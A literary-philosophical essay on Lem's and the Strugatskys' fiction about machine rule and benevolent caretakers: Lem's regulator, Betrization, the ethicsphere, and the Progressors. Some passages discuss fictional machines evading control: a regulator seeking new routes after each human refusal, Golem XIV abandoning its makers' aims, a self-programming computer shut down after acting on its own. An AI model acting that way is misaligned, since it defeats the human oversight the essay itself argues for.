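The second premise does not fit the Soviet schemes. Kantorovich's prices and Glushkov's planning dialogue were algorithms in Lem's sense, so a clerk with enough time could have checked every step. The resulting national plan could still have served a bad goal or used false data, but it would not have been a black box. Lem's argument would apply to OGAS only if its designers had allowed it to find its own methods.

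The story about tooth decay hardly needs the second premise. The regulator published what it had found and what it planned to do, and a machine with fully readable rules could have done the same damage. The argument depends much more on the fifth premise, which is also the weakest. Lem made his advisers careless. The correlation came from figures about human beings, so the advisers could have compared the birth rates of families that took different medicines. They could also have refused every measure whose effect nobody had explained.

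Lem could have answered that a regulator dealing with millions of connections would propose far more measures than any committee could investigate. That answer works for a machine that acts on everything at once, but not so well for one that takes a few measures at a time and waits to see their effects. So the danger depends partly on how much power people give the machine and how fast they let it act. Even slow tests would miss some harm that takes generations to appear. But human governments also act on connections they do not understand, as they did when they approved thalidomide, a medicine Lem mentioned that caused birth defects around 1960. A regulator of Lem's kind would do this more often, and would keep looking for another route after each refusal.

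### People as final judges

Lem did not think the advisory body would work. In most cases its members would not know whether to pull the brake. If they pulled it too often, regulation would exist only in name and society would fall into chaos. It was also unclear whose interests they would represent. He thought such a body in the United States would prevent free health care, just as opposition had stopped President Kennedy's proposals.

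Lem still concluded that decisions "should always remain in human hands", and not only because of the risk of accidents. People, he argued, want to know about their whole society, while a part of a machine needs only the information for its own work. A society may also agree with its regulator's aims at first but later want to explore space or redesign the human body, while the machine still serves the old aim.

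A regulator can also choose only among the states that a system allows. If private ownership is untouchable, force may be the only way to keep the economy steady, and Lem compared the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps. His examples in these pages come from capitalism, and he named tyranny, absolutism and fascism as the outcome. A Polish reader could have replaced private ownership with the party's leading role without changing the reasoning.

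Lem wanted a cybernetic sociology instead of a ruling machine. Scientists would use black boxes to model a society and study what might happen to it, and people would decide what to do. This differs from the advisory body because a model has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a working regulator keeps running until somebody stops it.

Lem's arrangement is a safeguard against the plan for the water supply, but it helps less with the tooth medicine. A minister who faces a crisis and cannot check the recommendation he is given knows no more than the advisers did, and he may approve the same measure. The arrangement does ensure that a particular person has made the decision, so the public can question that person and demand a reversal.

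### Kołakowski's review and later readers

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed Lem's *Summa Technologiae* in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964. He praised its intellectual quality but complained that Lem mixed information with fantasy until nobody could tell them apart. He joked that plans for travel between galaxies were useful in a country that dreamed of a reliable telephone line from Warsaw to the suburb of Pruszków. More seriously, he called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone convinced that every real human problem has a technical solution.

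Lem answered that he was an ideologist only in the sense that a man in a dinghy at sea is one if he believes he must use his oars and sail well or the trip will end badly. He had written that only another technology could cure the effects of technology because he thought it was true, and he denied writing it out of enthusiasm. In 1991 he resumed the quarrel, claiming that virtual reality had vindicated a part of the book that Kołakowski had treated as fiction. Kołakowski replied that Lem seemed hurt because humanity did not admire him enough.

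Majewski thinks the dispute rested on a misunderstanding, since the review was far from a complete condemnation. Kołakowski's charge is largely wrong about the chapter on government, where Lem argues against using machines to solve a problem that many technicians hoped to solve that way. The charge fits Lem's alternative better, because he thought there must be a best number of commands and prohibitions for any society and hoped that scientists could approach it with better and better models. He did add that people would freely choose what the models should optimise, which leaves open the question that had divided the Soviet economists.

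Recent readers disagree about how well the argument has lasted. In 2018 Majewski judged that the chapter had aged the worst of any in the book, because computers had developed in a different direction. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits Lem with predicting that machines shaped by something like evolution would surpass machines programmed rule by rule, as trained neural networks have since done.

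In *Existential Technologies*, the media theorist Bogna Konior uses "cryptocracy" to mean deferring too much responsibility to machines, a broader sense than the secret rule that Lem described. Konior also concludes from the book that people do not control the results of their own designs either, because every action has consequences that nobody intended. Lem similarly remarked of the steel mill that a human manager often cannot foresee the distant effects of a decision. If so, leaving decisions to people does not guarantee good results, and the case for it has to rest on people's wish to choose their own aims.

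## Lem's stories of machines that make people safe, orderly or happy

Lem tested people's wish to choose their own aims in his fiction by imagining machines and treatments that largely deliver what people asked for. When Csicsery-Ronay (1986) asked about his method in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, Lem agreed that readers could regard many of his works as models of the problems that interested him most. Kobiela (2022), in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, reads the two most detailed of these models as thought experiments. Each has a base, what Lem assumes about the technique, and a result, the society he thinks would follow. A novelist can make any result follow from any base, so the stories work as arguments only where a reader can check how the result follows.

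### Order without compulsion

Ijon Tichy, a space traveller given to tall stories, narrates *The Star Diaries*. In the Twenty-fourth Voyage he reaches the planet of the Indiots, whose factory owners have installed machines that need no workers. The dismissed workers cannot buy what the machines make, so goods pile up while people starve. The Indiots do not share out the goods because their highest law guarantees freedom, and they think sharing would infringe the owners' freedom. Instead, they give all power to a machine and ask it to bring order while respecting everybody's liberty. It builds a handsome palace, turns the citizens who enter into shiny discs, and lays the discs out across the planet in pleasing patterns.

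The machine has met both conditions, because the discs are in perfect order and the citizens walked into the palace voluntarily. The fault lies in the goal, which did not require that the people being put in order stay alive. A cleverer machine would only have made better patterns. The Indiots share the blame because they had ruled out the one obvious remedy before they asked for help.

*Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (Jarzębski, 1977) counts the tale among Lem's political satires. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* dates its first publication to 1954, when a story about heartless factory owners would have suited a Polish publisher. The discs would also fit any government that cares more about a tidy plan than about the people in it.

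### Betrization

*Return from the Stars* (1961) is a serious novel. The astronaut Hal Bregg comes home from an expedition to the star Fomalhaut that has taken ten years for him and 127 years on Earth. While he was away, betrization became compulsory for all children. The procedure, named after its fictional inventors Bennet, Trimaldi and Zakharov, uses enzymes that act on the developing forebrain early in life. Bregg looks it up and reads that it cuts aggressive drives by 80 to 88 per cent, prevents people from linking aggression with pleasure, and cuts their capacity to risk their own lives by an average of 87 per cent. Only 18 per cent of treated people could stage a murder on a dummy, and only if they were completely certain it was a dummy.

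A treated person doesn't kill because killing never occurs to him as something to do, not because he obeys a ban. Kobiela takes this to mean that he can imagine killing but has no urge to do it, since the procedure is supposed to leave intelligence and personality unchanged.

Bregg finds a world without war, but also one of weak feelings, thin culture and little curiosity, where people have given up exploring space and don't miss it. A review on Lem.pl, Lem's official site, quotes an old physician's verdict: "Everything is now lukewarm." Sobota (2022), in *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości*, quotes another character, who tells Bregg that people abolished the hell of the passions and discovered that heaven had gone too. When Bregg boxes with his fellow astronaut Olaf, as they used to do, he sees a woman's white face at a window and freezes, and Olaf's next punch knocks him down.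 He comes to think of betrization as a mutilation.

The weak point in the novel's case against betrization is that the procedure removes both aggression and the taste for risk only because Lem decided it should. Kobiela doubts that the two are necessarily linked. The gains in the novel come from the loss of aggression, while most of what Bregg misses, such as the expeditions and the intensity, went with the loss of risk. A milder betrization that removed only aggression would escape much of his criticism. Kobiela also points out that Lem changed other things about this future, including giving people mastery over gravity, so a reader cannot tell how much of the dullness comes from betrization. The critic Peter Swirski titled his chapter on the subject "Betrization Is the Worst Solution… Except for All Others".

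Kobiela suspects, however, that Lem's real subject was safety. If so, the loss of risk is the fault of the goal rather than the enzymes, because a society that puts safety first has as much reason to remove recklessness as violence. Lem's own account supports this. Sobota quotes his letter to the director Aleksander Ford, who was considering a film of the book. In it, Lem gave the book's message as "it is worth flying to the stars" and warned that too much comfort could ruin people's humanity.

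Lem was not satisfied with the novel. According to Kucharczyk (2022), he wrote in *Science Fiction and Futurology* that he had set out to deal with the innate evil of human nature but had produced a romance, and that he had oversimplified the problem of improving society. He also thought that people who dread every show of strength would eventually become depressed and neurotic, and that gentler individuals alone would not repair bad institutions. Bregg does accept the new society in the end, after a moment of rapture in the mountains. Jarzębski notes that several of Lem's heroes likewise come to terms with a strange world through its beauty, without understanding it.

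### Trurl and the measurement of happiness

Trurl and Klapaucius are robot inventors in Lem's comic tales. Barnouw (1979) writes in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds* that they are sure they know what happiness is and think they only have to work out how to produce it.

In "Altruizine" Trurl hears from a hermit, Bonhomius, about a drug that passes each person's feelings on to everyone nearby. Bonhomius expects it to make people kinder, since anyone who feels a neighbour's toothache will want to get him to a dentist, and anyone who shares his joy will want more of it for him. When he tries the drug on a human community, people attack those in pain or chase them off, and they crowd round a newly married couple to enjoy the wedding night. The drug works as intended, but Bonhomius was wrong about motives, because someone who feels another person's pain has a reason to end his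 own share of it, and driving the sufferer out of range is quicker than curing him.

Trurl does the experimenting himself in "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness". He first builds a machine that is blissful whatever it looks at, and Klapaucius objects that it would be just as blissful looking at somebody's misery. Trurl then devises a unit of happiness, the hed, equal to the relief a person feels on removing a nail from his boot after walking on it for four miles. He breeds tiny societies under a microscope using various recipes for happiness, and they go wrong one after another.

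As the joke about the nail shows, a planner ordered to maximise heds could do well by handing out nails, because the unit measures relief from an earlier injury. The economists at CEMI who wanted an optimality criterion for the Soviet plan had the same difficulty, since any single measure of satisfaction rewards whatever raises it. Kobiela cites the tale as an excellent illustration of Lem's belief that well-intentioned reformers do harm.

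### Golem XIV

The machine in *Golem XIV* (1981) will not look after anybody. The American military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers as strategists, but by the time Golem has outgrown its makers' understanding, it cares about philosophy rather than war. It lectures human audiences for a while and then falls silent. Sobota describes the tone of the lectures as a mixture of irony, admiration and compassion, but says that Golem has no personality and puts on these feelings to make conversation easier.

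Golem tells its listeners that evolution never aimed to produce human beings, that organisms exist to carry the genetic code, and that reason was a by-product. Golem was a by-product in much the same way, since its makers wanted victory and got a mind with other interests. The generals' method was at fault, because they increased the machine's intelligence and assumed that it would share their purposes. The Indiots had the opposite problem, with a machine that never strayed from its instructions.

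### How the ethicsphere works

Lem returned to the prevention of violence in *Observation on the Spot* (1982), twenty-one years after *Return from the Stars*, this time by means that don't alter the brain. Tichy learns that on an earlier voyage he mistook an amusement park on a moon for the planet Entia, so he travels to the real Entia to correct his report. Its people are intelligent birds who live in two hostile states, Kurdlandia and Luzania, which Lem meant as an allegory of East and West. With Luzania, the rich, liberal state, he wanted to show how such a society might produce a synthetic ethics as a prosthesis for moral norms that had collapsed.

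Kobiela traces the project to the teaching of Xirax, Entia's counterpart to Plato. Xirax holds that saving a life would be as easy as taking one in an impartial world, and easier in a kind one. The actual world is unjust to life, because destroying, tormenting and killing are all easier than their opposites. The Luzanians try to reverse this by building the ethicsphere, an environment full of molecule-sized logic units that physically stop people from harming one another. Lem calls these units *bystry*, roughly "quick-witted ones". They are supposed to make ethical rules as binding as physical laws, so that a citizen can no more injure his neighbour than walk through a wall.

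The devices have to recognise an attack and then make it fail. The director of the Institute for the Ennoblement of the Environment demonstrates this by politely asking Tichy to slap him in the face. When Tichy swings, his jacket sleeve goes rigid, and it softens as he gives up the idea. The director explains that the devices detect the adrenaline, slight muscle tension and change in the skin's electrical charge that come with the intention to attack. Tichy takes off his jacket and notices that his shirt is about to react too. The delighted director urges him to take that off as well. Stripped to the waist, Tichy swings again, and his feet shoot apart as if the floor were oiled ice.

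The devices also look for signs of fear in the victim, from which Kobiela infers that a well-matched sadist and masochist could carry on undisturbed. Lem thought the devices might learn to tell a boxing match from an assault by using a refined lie detector. The two astronauts' fight might therefore have gone ahead in Luzania, though without any damage. The ethicsphere also cushions collisions, breaks down poisons and prevents disease. It can even offer a kind of immortality, with the devices taking over the body's processes. In a half-joking magazine piece of 1980, "My Three Wishes", Lem described particles that would take the energy out of anything moving very fast. Bomb splinters would drift so slowly that people could pick them out of the air by hand.

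The devices rely on bodily signs and detect evil only as physical attack, so they should miss plenty of harm. They have nothing to detect when a swindler calmly signs a document that ruins his partner, or when a parent neglects a child. They also cannot protect a Luzanian who crosses into Kurdlandia, which has no ethicsphere.

### How the Luzanians respond

Many Luzanians cross the border into a poorer and more oppressive country to spend time in surroundings that do not look after them. Others look for gaps in the protection at home. One group kidnaps Tichy in the hope of being able to kill him, because he comes from another planet and the devices have no experience of him.

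Lem explains this restlessness in a debate on the way to Entia. Tichy has brought computer simulations of Bertrand Russell, Karl Popper and other thinkers, whose argument Hryniewicz (2023) follows closely in *Granice modernizacji, rubieże utopii*. The specialists on Luzania report that each increase in comfort and safety looks like an improvement, yet nobody can bear the best state once engineers have fixed it precisely. At some unknown point, progress turns into its opposite. The Luzanians hoped to solve this by fitting the environment's kindness to each person. Russell and Popper answer that merely knowing that something beyond their reach had arranged their fate would incite people to revolt.

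The Luzanians cannot easily take the ethicsphere down, because they can no longer understand it. Their scientists had accumulated so much knowledge that computers needed years, sometimes decades, to check whether someone had already studied a question. They ended human research and left the work to the devices. After that, Lem writes, no one could say whether people directed the devices or the devices directed people. He rules out a machine rebellion, since the machines can no more rebel than wheat in a field. They keep doing what their makers intended, better and better, until they do it in ways nobody could have guessed at the start. Lem compares this to a carriage whose horses obey the reins at first and then run faster and faster along an unknown road, except that a driver can turn horses round.

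The episodes with the kidnappers and the day trippers leave open whether the Luzanians were wrong to create the ethicsphere. Near the end of the novel, the ancient philosopher Anix tells Tichy that it was a drowning man's straw, never a vision of perfection. Luzania had been close to a war that would have destroyed it. Anix says that prosperity had bred a violence of despair and that the Luzanians had no other way out. Lem does not suggest an alternative, so readers who fault them have to propose their own.

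### What safety leaves of morality

Betrization works from inside a person, while the ethicsphere works from outside. Kobiela treats this as the central difference between them, and several others follow from it.

| | Betrization | Ethicsphere |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The child's brain, once | The surroundings, all the time |
| What happens to a violent wish | It does not form | It forms and comes to nothing |
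| Boxing and climbing | Hardly anyone would want to | Possible, but without the danger |
| A violent stranger | Can attack anyone he meets | Cannot land a blow |
| A citizen who goes abroad | Remains peaceful | Can hurt people and get hurt |

Most commentators prefer the ethicsphere because it leaves the person intact. The philosopher Adam Grobler described the Luzanians as people who can be evil to each other, "but only with a powerless evil". Kobiela reports that Łukasz Kucharczyk disagrees and thinks Luzania is morally more doubtful than Bregg's Earth. A treated person never wants to hit anyone, but a Luzanian wants to and fails every time, and Kucharczyk expects this to cause a particular frustration that builds up.

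In *The Philosophy of Chance*, Lem made a different complaint: Luzanians behave decently because of external compulsion, not because they have made a morality their own. He called them "synthetically incapacitated". In the novel, the simulated Russell talks of invisible straitjackets and tiny individual prisons, and says that any sufficiently strong drive towards universal happiness ends in building jails. Kobiela finds the prison comparison unconvincing because a prison takes away a person's freedom, while the ethicsphere only stops certain acts from succeeding.

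Kobiela's reply can be taken further. A Luzanian still decides whether to try to hit his neighbour, so he can still be a good or bad person in what he attempts, and a guard who looked only at his intentions would have plenty to record. He does lose the chance to show restraint when it matters, because his neighbour is safe whatever he decides. That is a real loss, but people constantly accept it on a smaller scale, as when shops lock their doors at night, and nobody thinks less of a town's morals for that.

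Another of the novel's philosophers, Xaimarnox, makes a stronger point, which concerns kindness more than violence. When everyone has everything, he says, helping people becomes as senseless as giving alms to a millionaire. He thinks nothing destroys what is human in a person like bliss that comes free and without the help of others. But abundance causes this, not the devices that stiffen sleeves, and a country could have one without the other. Kobiela makes this objection to both novels as thought experiments, since Luzania's wealth and peculiar politics are mixed up with the ethicsphere and a reader cannot separate their effects.

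Kobiela also thinks the names have misled people. He would call the ethicsphere a "securitosphere", because it has little to do with ethics as philosophers have usually understood it. Readers have criticised it for failing to make people virtuous, when they should have asked whether it keeps people alive and what they lose in exchange.

### Did Lem approve?

The case that he did begins with Finkelstein, Tichy's lawyer, whose simulation also takes part in the debate on the ship. Finkelstein tells the philosophers that he entered a death camp at fifteen. A deputy commandant kept him alive to clean his rooms, liked the look of his back, and had a prisoner tattoo a picture on it, because he wanted a lampshade for his wife's birthday. The wife died in an air raid before the picture was finished, and Finkelstein lived. Since then he has thought that an absence of misfortune should be enough for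 people, and that certain things may not be done for the sake of anything else. A speaker in the novel grants that preventing evil is itself an evil for those who are miserable without the misery of others, and concludes, "But let them be unhappy."

Lem had gone into hiding in occupied Lwów because of his Jewish origins. In a later article that Kobiela quotes, Jarzębski argues that the horror of the war drove Lem to try repeatedly to design a safe and happy society, and that Lem saw this as a duty of scholars. In his essay on the technology of ethics, Lem wrote that technology could support ethics by preventing evil.

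The straitjackets and the kidnappers count against this, as does Lem's remark, in a late essay on intelligent clothing, that he would do without any garment that took such an interest in him. Sobota calls Luzania a paradise that soon proves to be hell, and compares Lem to Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas, who criticize the biological improvement of human beings. That comparison suits betrization better than the ethicsphere, which does not improve people. Kobiela thinks that pessimism slightly prevails in Lem, but that it does not follow from the idea of preventing evil by technical means. He suspects Lem of playing devil's advocate by exaggerating the drawbacks and understating the benefits.

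Finkelstein's speech is hard to fit into a simple condemnation, because nobody in the debate has an answer to it. Lem's dislike of attentive underwear is a weaker objection than it looks. He could refuse to wear such a shirt, but so could a would-be murderer, and other people would then lose protection. So the Luzanians could not simply leave the matter to individual choice. Lem admitted that the synthetic goodness in his novel had turned out to be "highly suspect". He wrote that he did not think there was an answer in the abstract to whether people ought to submit to such care.

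## The Strugatskys on caretakers who know better

Lem asked whether people ought to submit to the care of something wiser. Arkady Strugatsky (1925–1991), a military translator from Japanese, and his brother Boris (1933–2012), an astronomer, wrote more often about those who offer such care and whether they have the right to offer it. In their fiction the caretaker may be a more advanced human society, an alien civilisation or the unseen organisers of an experiment, but it is seldom a machine.

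Machines play only a small part in the Strugatskys' novels. In *Far Rainbow* (1963), scientists recall the Massachusetts Machine, an extremely fast, self-programming computer. Its builders switched it off after a few minutes because it had begun to act on its own, and nobody in the story knows what it would have done next. Later novels mention a planet-wide information store that anyone on Earth may consult. It resembles the common data bank that Glushkov wanted for OGAS, but it gives no orders. The novels therefore bear on machine government only indirectly, through caretakers who, like Lem's regulator, know more than the people in their care and usually act without explaining themselves.

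### The Earth that sends the agents

About ten of the books share a future that readers call the Noon Universe, after *Noon: 22nd Century* (1961). Communism has won, machines do most of the manual work and goods are abundant, much as in Ivan Yefremov's slightly earlier utopia. A World Council governs the planet, and doctors and teachers hold 60 per cent of its seats. Children live in small groups at boarding schools, with a teacher who knows each of them well and guides them towards work that suits them.

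The brothers wrote little about how this Earth plans its economy, because most goods are so abundant that nobody needs to allocate them as Gosplan did. Where something is still scarce, people fall back on old habits. The planet Rainbow in *Far Rainbow* belongs to physicists, who queue for a device called the ulmotron and trick one another out of their turns.

The Council decides on contact with other civilisations and on research that might endanger everyone, and it can make medical treatment compulsory. In *The Time Wanderers* (1985), known in Russian as *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, doctors give newborn babies a treatment that strengthens the body's defences, and the Council makes it voluntary after many expectant mothers refuse it. Hardly anyone in these books campaigns for office or fears the police, and people accept decisions because they trust those who make them.

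The brothers showed this trust at its most attractive in the disaster that ends *Far Rainbow*. An experiment sets off a wave that will destroy all life on the planet, and the one starship in reach can carry only a fraction of the inhabitants. The colonists gather to choose between saving the children and saving the scientists with their irreplaceable results. The ship's captain, Leonid Gorbovsky, tells them they have nothing to decide, because the nursery children are already on board. The crowd is relieved. He has taken a terrible choice away from several hundred people without asking them, and most readers will think he was right. He also gives up his own place on the ship, which few other caretakers in the novels have to do.

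### What to ask of a god

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), historians from Earth work under cover on a planet still in its Middle Ages. Their institute lets them observe, save individuals and nudge events slowly, but they may not kill. The brothers first called such agents Progressors in *Beetle in the Anthill* (1979). The hero of *Hard to Be a God*, Anton, has spent five years in the kingdom of Arkanar as the nobleman Don Rumata. The king's minister, Don Reba, has ordered his grey-uniformed troops to hunt down everyone who can read. Then, in one night, the black monks of the Holy Order slaughter the greys and take the country.

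Rumata gets the physician Budach out of prison and gives him a meal. Budach thinks that nobody can reduce the amount of evil in the world, and that society naturally forms a pyramid, as grain does when it pours from a sack and each kernel clings to the next. Rumata asks what he would advise the Almighty to do to make the world good, and answers each proposal as God would.

| Budach's request | Rumata's answer |
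|---|---|
| Give people plenty of food and wine, with clothes and shelter | The strong will take it from the weak, who will stay poor |
| Bring the cruel rulers to reason | Cruelty is their strength, and without it other cruel men will replace them |
| Punish the cruel, so that the strong lose the wish to be cruel | The strongest of the weak will move up and become cruel in turn, until God has to punish everybody |
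| Let everyone have everything, and stop people taking it from one another | They will forget work, lose their taste for life and become pets that God must feed and clothe for ever |
| Give them less, and gradually | Gradually, they will take whatever they need for themselves |
| Make them love work and knowledge above all else | That would deprive them of their history and put another humanity in their place |
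| Wipe us out and create us again, more perfect, or leave us to go our own way | "I cannot do that" |

In his replies about food, rulers and punishment, Rumata predicts that each gift would leave the relations of power unchanged, and that those relations would decide who enjoys it. This is plausible for Arkanar, but Rumata was born on a planet with abundance and no cruel rulers, so he knows that such a hierarchy can end. His warning about pets doesn't hold everywhere either, since people on his Earth have all they need and still enjoy work. He can only mean that people who are given abundance, without having built it themselves, will go soft.

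The answer to "gradually" gives hardly any reason to think a gift would do harm. Even if people will eventually provide for themselves, a gift would spare those who die in the meantime, and carts full of corpses creak past the window during this conversation. Budach could have raised this objection, but he laughs awkwardly and admits that the matter is harder than he had thought.

Only the request for a love of work and knowledge would succeed. Rumata silently recalls that his colleagues once considered exactly this, using mass hypnosis from three satellites above the equator. He objects that the people the god set out to help would no longer exist. This is the best objection in the dialogue because it holds even if the plan works, and it would apply equally to Lem's betrization. But the teachers of the Noon Earth also bring up children to love work and knowledge. The difference must lie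 in the method, since a pupil can argue with a teacher and leave the school, while the people of Arkanar would have no way to argue with the hypnosis.

Rumata's last answer covers both halves of Budach's last request. He will not remake these people, and he can't leave them alone either.

### The rebel's complaint

The rebel leader Arata then makes a more practical request, for lightning to burn down the castles. Rumata once rescued him by helicopter, so Arata has concluded that the priests were right about gods. Rumata refuses, giving the minor reason that Arata is mortal and the weapon might pass into dirtier hands. He keeps the main reason to himself. Arata might win and become a good king, but he would reward his comrades with land, which is worthless to them without serfs, and the former rebels would become the new barons.

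Arata answers that Rumata does harm just by being there. He used to fight every battle as if it were his last. Now he senses Rumata's strength behind him and saves himself for the decisive battles in which the gods will take part. He tells Rumata to go back to the sky, or hand over the lightning, or draw his swords and lead. The institute's rules are based on the assumption that an agent who refrains from acting leaves events as they were. Arata has shown that this stops being true once anyone knows what the agent could do.

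The best argument for intervention comes from the people who suffer from the restraint. Rumata's lover, Kira, asks where his powerful friends were while soldiers killed the boy who guarded her door. Don Kondor, the senior agent, tells Rumata too late that he should have killed, kidnapped or exiled Reba. Rumata himself reckons that the coup has wiped out twenty years of the historians' work in the empire. The replies to Budach don't answer this argument, because they all concern remaking a whole society. Saving one physician from the stake doesn't make anyone a pet or put a new tyrant on the throne. Removing one minister falls somewhere between saving one person and remaking a society. Rumata dismisses it as pointless once the Order has won, but that doesn't show it would have been pointless a month earlier.

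In the end the Order's men kill Kira, and Rumata fights his way across the city to Reba, killing many people on the way. His colleagues put the city to sleep and take him home. The policy that barred him from killing one official was meant to keep him and his colleagues free of guilt, but it led to a massacre.

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972) the Strugatskys returned to the idea of asking a god for help, this time without a list of requests. The smuggler Redrick Schuhart reaches a golden sphere, left behind by alien visitors, which supposedly grants wishes. He has come for his sick daughter and has let a young man die to get there. Unable to put his wish into words, he tells the sphere to look into his soul and work out what he wants, then repeats the dead man's cry for happiness for everyone, free. Theopolis Institute's *Let us Fix the World* (2021), an essay by a Polish pastor, treats the wish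 as so general that it is almost meaningless, but also as the first sign that Schuhart is becoming a better man. Budach listed what he wanted, whereas Schuhart lets the sphere choose the ends as well as the means. The book ends before anyone learns what the sphere does with his wish.

### Intentions and readings

The Strugatsky brothers first planned *Hard to Be a God* as a "fun story" in the spirit of *The Three Musketeers*, Boris Strugatsky recalled in his afterword (Strange Horizons, 2015). In December 1962, Khrushchev raged at modern artists at an exhibition in the Manezh hall in Moscow, and a campaign against writers and painters followed. Gerhard (2018), in *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel*, quotes the brothers' account of their reaction: "Hopes for a bright future are out." They wrote that communism meant freedom and creative work to them, but that to the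 country's managers it meant a population that carried out the Party's instructions quickly and with pleasure.

It is harder to establish than this suggests how far the brothers meant to criticise the Soviet Union. Husmann (2004), in *The question of genre in the novels and novellas*, notes that they denied in several published interviews that they had meant to criticise the country openly, but Soviet writers could hardly have told a Soviet magazine anything else. The later testimony is biased the other way, because Boris began in the 1980s to reassess their joint work in the light of liberalism and dissent, according to the encyclopedia article *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky*. The changes to the plan in 1963 are better evidence than either, since the brothers made them before they had any audience to please.

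Critics read the novel's view of history in at least three ways. Albanese, in *È difficile essere un dio*, thinks the brothers denied that anyone could really influence history, which they compared to a one-way road. As a boy, Anton walks down such a road against the sign and finds a skeleton chained to a machine gun. Gomel (1995), in *The Poetics of Censorship*, accepts the one-way road but notes that the plot contradicts it. Fascists could not seize a medieval kingdom if history moved through fixed stages, and an alien planet would not have horses, barons and chickens. She concludes that the brothers left these gaps on purpose, so that readers would see Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia behind Arkanar. Gerhard finds a cyclical theory of history, close to Nietzsche's eternal return.

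Rumata's belief that Arata's victory would only turn history back gives Gerhard some support. But as Rumata walks past the hanged bodies after the coup, he silently addresses the unborn schoolchildren of a communist republic of Arkanar, who will one day read a dry summary of that night. Even at his lowest he expects the republic to come. He no longer believes that he can learn from the theory what to do before then, and he can hardly bear the suffering along the way.

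The critics also disagree about the agents. Gerhard cites Mark Lipovetsky's view that Soviet intellectuals of the 1960s saw a charming picture of themselves in the Progressors, cultured people trying to modernise the empty society around them. If Lipovetsky is right, the novel flatters the readers who most admired it, which helps explain why the Arkanar crowd has so few lines. Mark Amusin, whom Gerhard also quotes, reads Rumata's final rampage as a rebellion against both his instructions and the laws of history. Gerhard thinks Rumata regains his humanity through it. The Strugatskys were less certain. In the epilogue, back on Earth, a friend sees red on Anton's fingers and recoils before she realises it is strawberry juice.

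### What the towers held up

Maxim Kammerer, the young hero of *The Inhabited Island* (1969), has none of Rumata's training. He crashes on the planet Saraksh, in a poor and militarised country. It is covered with towers that the government describes as missile defences, but they broadcast radiation that makes most people believe whatever the authorities tell them. Twice a day a stronger burst throws them into ecstatic loyalty. A small minority feel only agonising pain, and the state hunts them as degenerates, although the rulers who control the system also belong to this minority.

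Some members of the underground want to destroy the towers, but others would rather capture them and broadcast something better. Kammerer blows up the control centre. Minutes later he learns that the feared official known as the Wanderer is Rudolf Sikorski, an agent from Earth who has spent years inside the regime preparing a rescue. Sikorski shouts at him, asking whether he has thought about the inflation, the coming famine and the exhausted soil. He also asks whether Kammerer knows that people deprived of the radiation will suffer withdrawal, and that about a fifth of them will go mad.

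Kammerer has considered none of this. The system was a black box to him, and he knew enough to call it evil but not what else depended on it. He replies that he will follow orders on the famine, but that nobody will build another centre while he is alive, even with the best intentions.

Sikorski makes the better case about consequences, and anyone who has to dismantle a bad institution can learn from his questions. But his plan required the population to keep believing what the rulers broadcast until he judged them ready to stop, and he had no one to check his judgement. The rule Kammerer followed led to deaths, but anyone can understand it and hold him to it. The novel doesn't describe the aftermath, and when Saraksh appears in a later book, agents from Earth are still working there.

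In his commentaries Boris recalled that the brothers, tired of rejections, had meant to write a harmless adventure about a young communist of the future. The censors demanded many changes before the 1971 book edition. The brothers had to drop the rulers' title, the Unknown Fathers, because it was too close to phrases about Soviet leaders, and change Maxim's Russian surname to the German-sounding Kammerer. The 1992 edition restored most of the original text, but Maxim kept his new name because he had by then appeared under it in two sequels.

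### Comfort and the experiment

In *The Second Invasion from Mars* (1967), Martians take over a provincial town, whose inhabitants have ancient Greek names, with very little violence. They supply a fast-growing blue grain, put down the drug trade and pay cash for donations of stomach juice. The narrator, a retired astronomy teacher called Apollo, worries mainly about his stamps and whether the new government will honour his pension. The local farmers like the grain, so they round up the partisans who attack the Martians.

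Apollo's son-in-law Charon, who fought with the partisans, argues that this is worse than conquest, because humanity has sold its independence for a handful of small change and will no longer decide anything about its own future. Apollo replies that people like him never decided anything anyway. They want quiet and a secure tomorrow, and they had neither while human governments were piling up atomic bombs. Gomel calls the book a study of conformism and betrayal, and the brothers certainly made Apollo ridiculous, but Charon doesn't answer his argument. Independence matters most to people who had a share in it, and citizens whose government never consulted them have learned not to miss it.

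The organisers in *The Doomed City* offer no comfort to the volunteers they have recruited from different countries and decades. The volunteers live in a city between a swamp and a desert, under a sun that switches on and off. Mentors in human form tell them they are taking part in an Experiment but never tell them its purpose. A machine periodically reassigns everyone to a new job, so a professor may collect rubbish and a rubbish collector may run a newspaper. Andrei Voronin, a young Stalinist from the Leningrad of 1951, accepts all this, just as he has accepted larger plans and trusted their purpose.

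The Experiment appears to go wrong, but nobody can be sure because nobody knows what would count as success. Fritz Geiger, a former German soldier, seizes power, abolishes the job machine and gives the city order and full shops. Andrei becomes one of his advisers. Then a man blows himself up in protest at a life without meaning, and Geiger cannot understand why, since he has given people everything they used to complain they lacked. Lem made a similar point with the Luzanians, but the Strugatskys' citizens live under a dictator, and their boredom may come as much from his rule as from the full shops.

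Boris recalled in Simi Press' *On censorship in the Soviet Union* that the brothers met in Komarovo in February 1970 to work on the book. They finished in 1972 with no hope of publishing it and left copies with friends. It came out only at the end of the 1980s. Boris wrote that they had wanted to show how a convinced fanatic loses his faith and has to live with nothing in its place. That is a different subject from the ethics of experimenting on people, and the reader never hears the Mentors' side.

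### When humans are the ones to be improved

In their last Noon novels the brothers put Earth in Arkanar's position. Humans have found traces of the Wanderers, a vanished or hidden civilisation far more powerful than their own. The human agents who did what they thought best for Saraksh in *The Inhabited Island* now have to ask whether the Wanderers are deciding what is best for humans.

*Beetle in the Anthill* opens in June 2178, when Sikorski, by now a chief of security on Earth, orders Kammerer to find a Progressor named Lev Abalkin. Forty years earlier, explorers had discovered thirteen human embryos in an incubator that the Wanderers had left on an uninhabited planet. The World Council let the children be born but kept their origin secret, even from them. It also arranged for them to work far from Earth, in case they carried a hidden program. Abalkin, one of the thirteen, had a gift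 for understanding animals, and his teacher wanted him to pursue it. The Council made him a Progressor against his inclination, putting security ahead of the trust between pupil and teacher on which Noon Earth depends.

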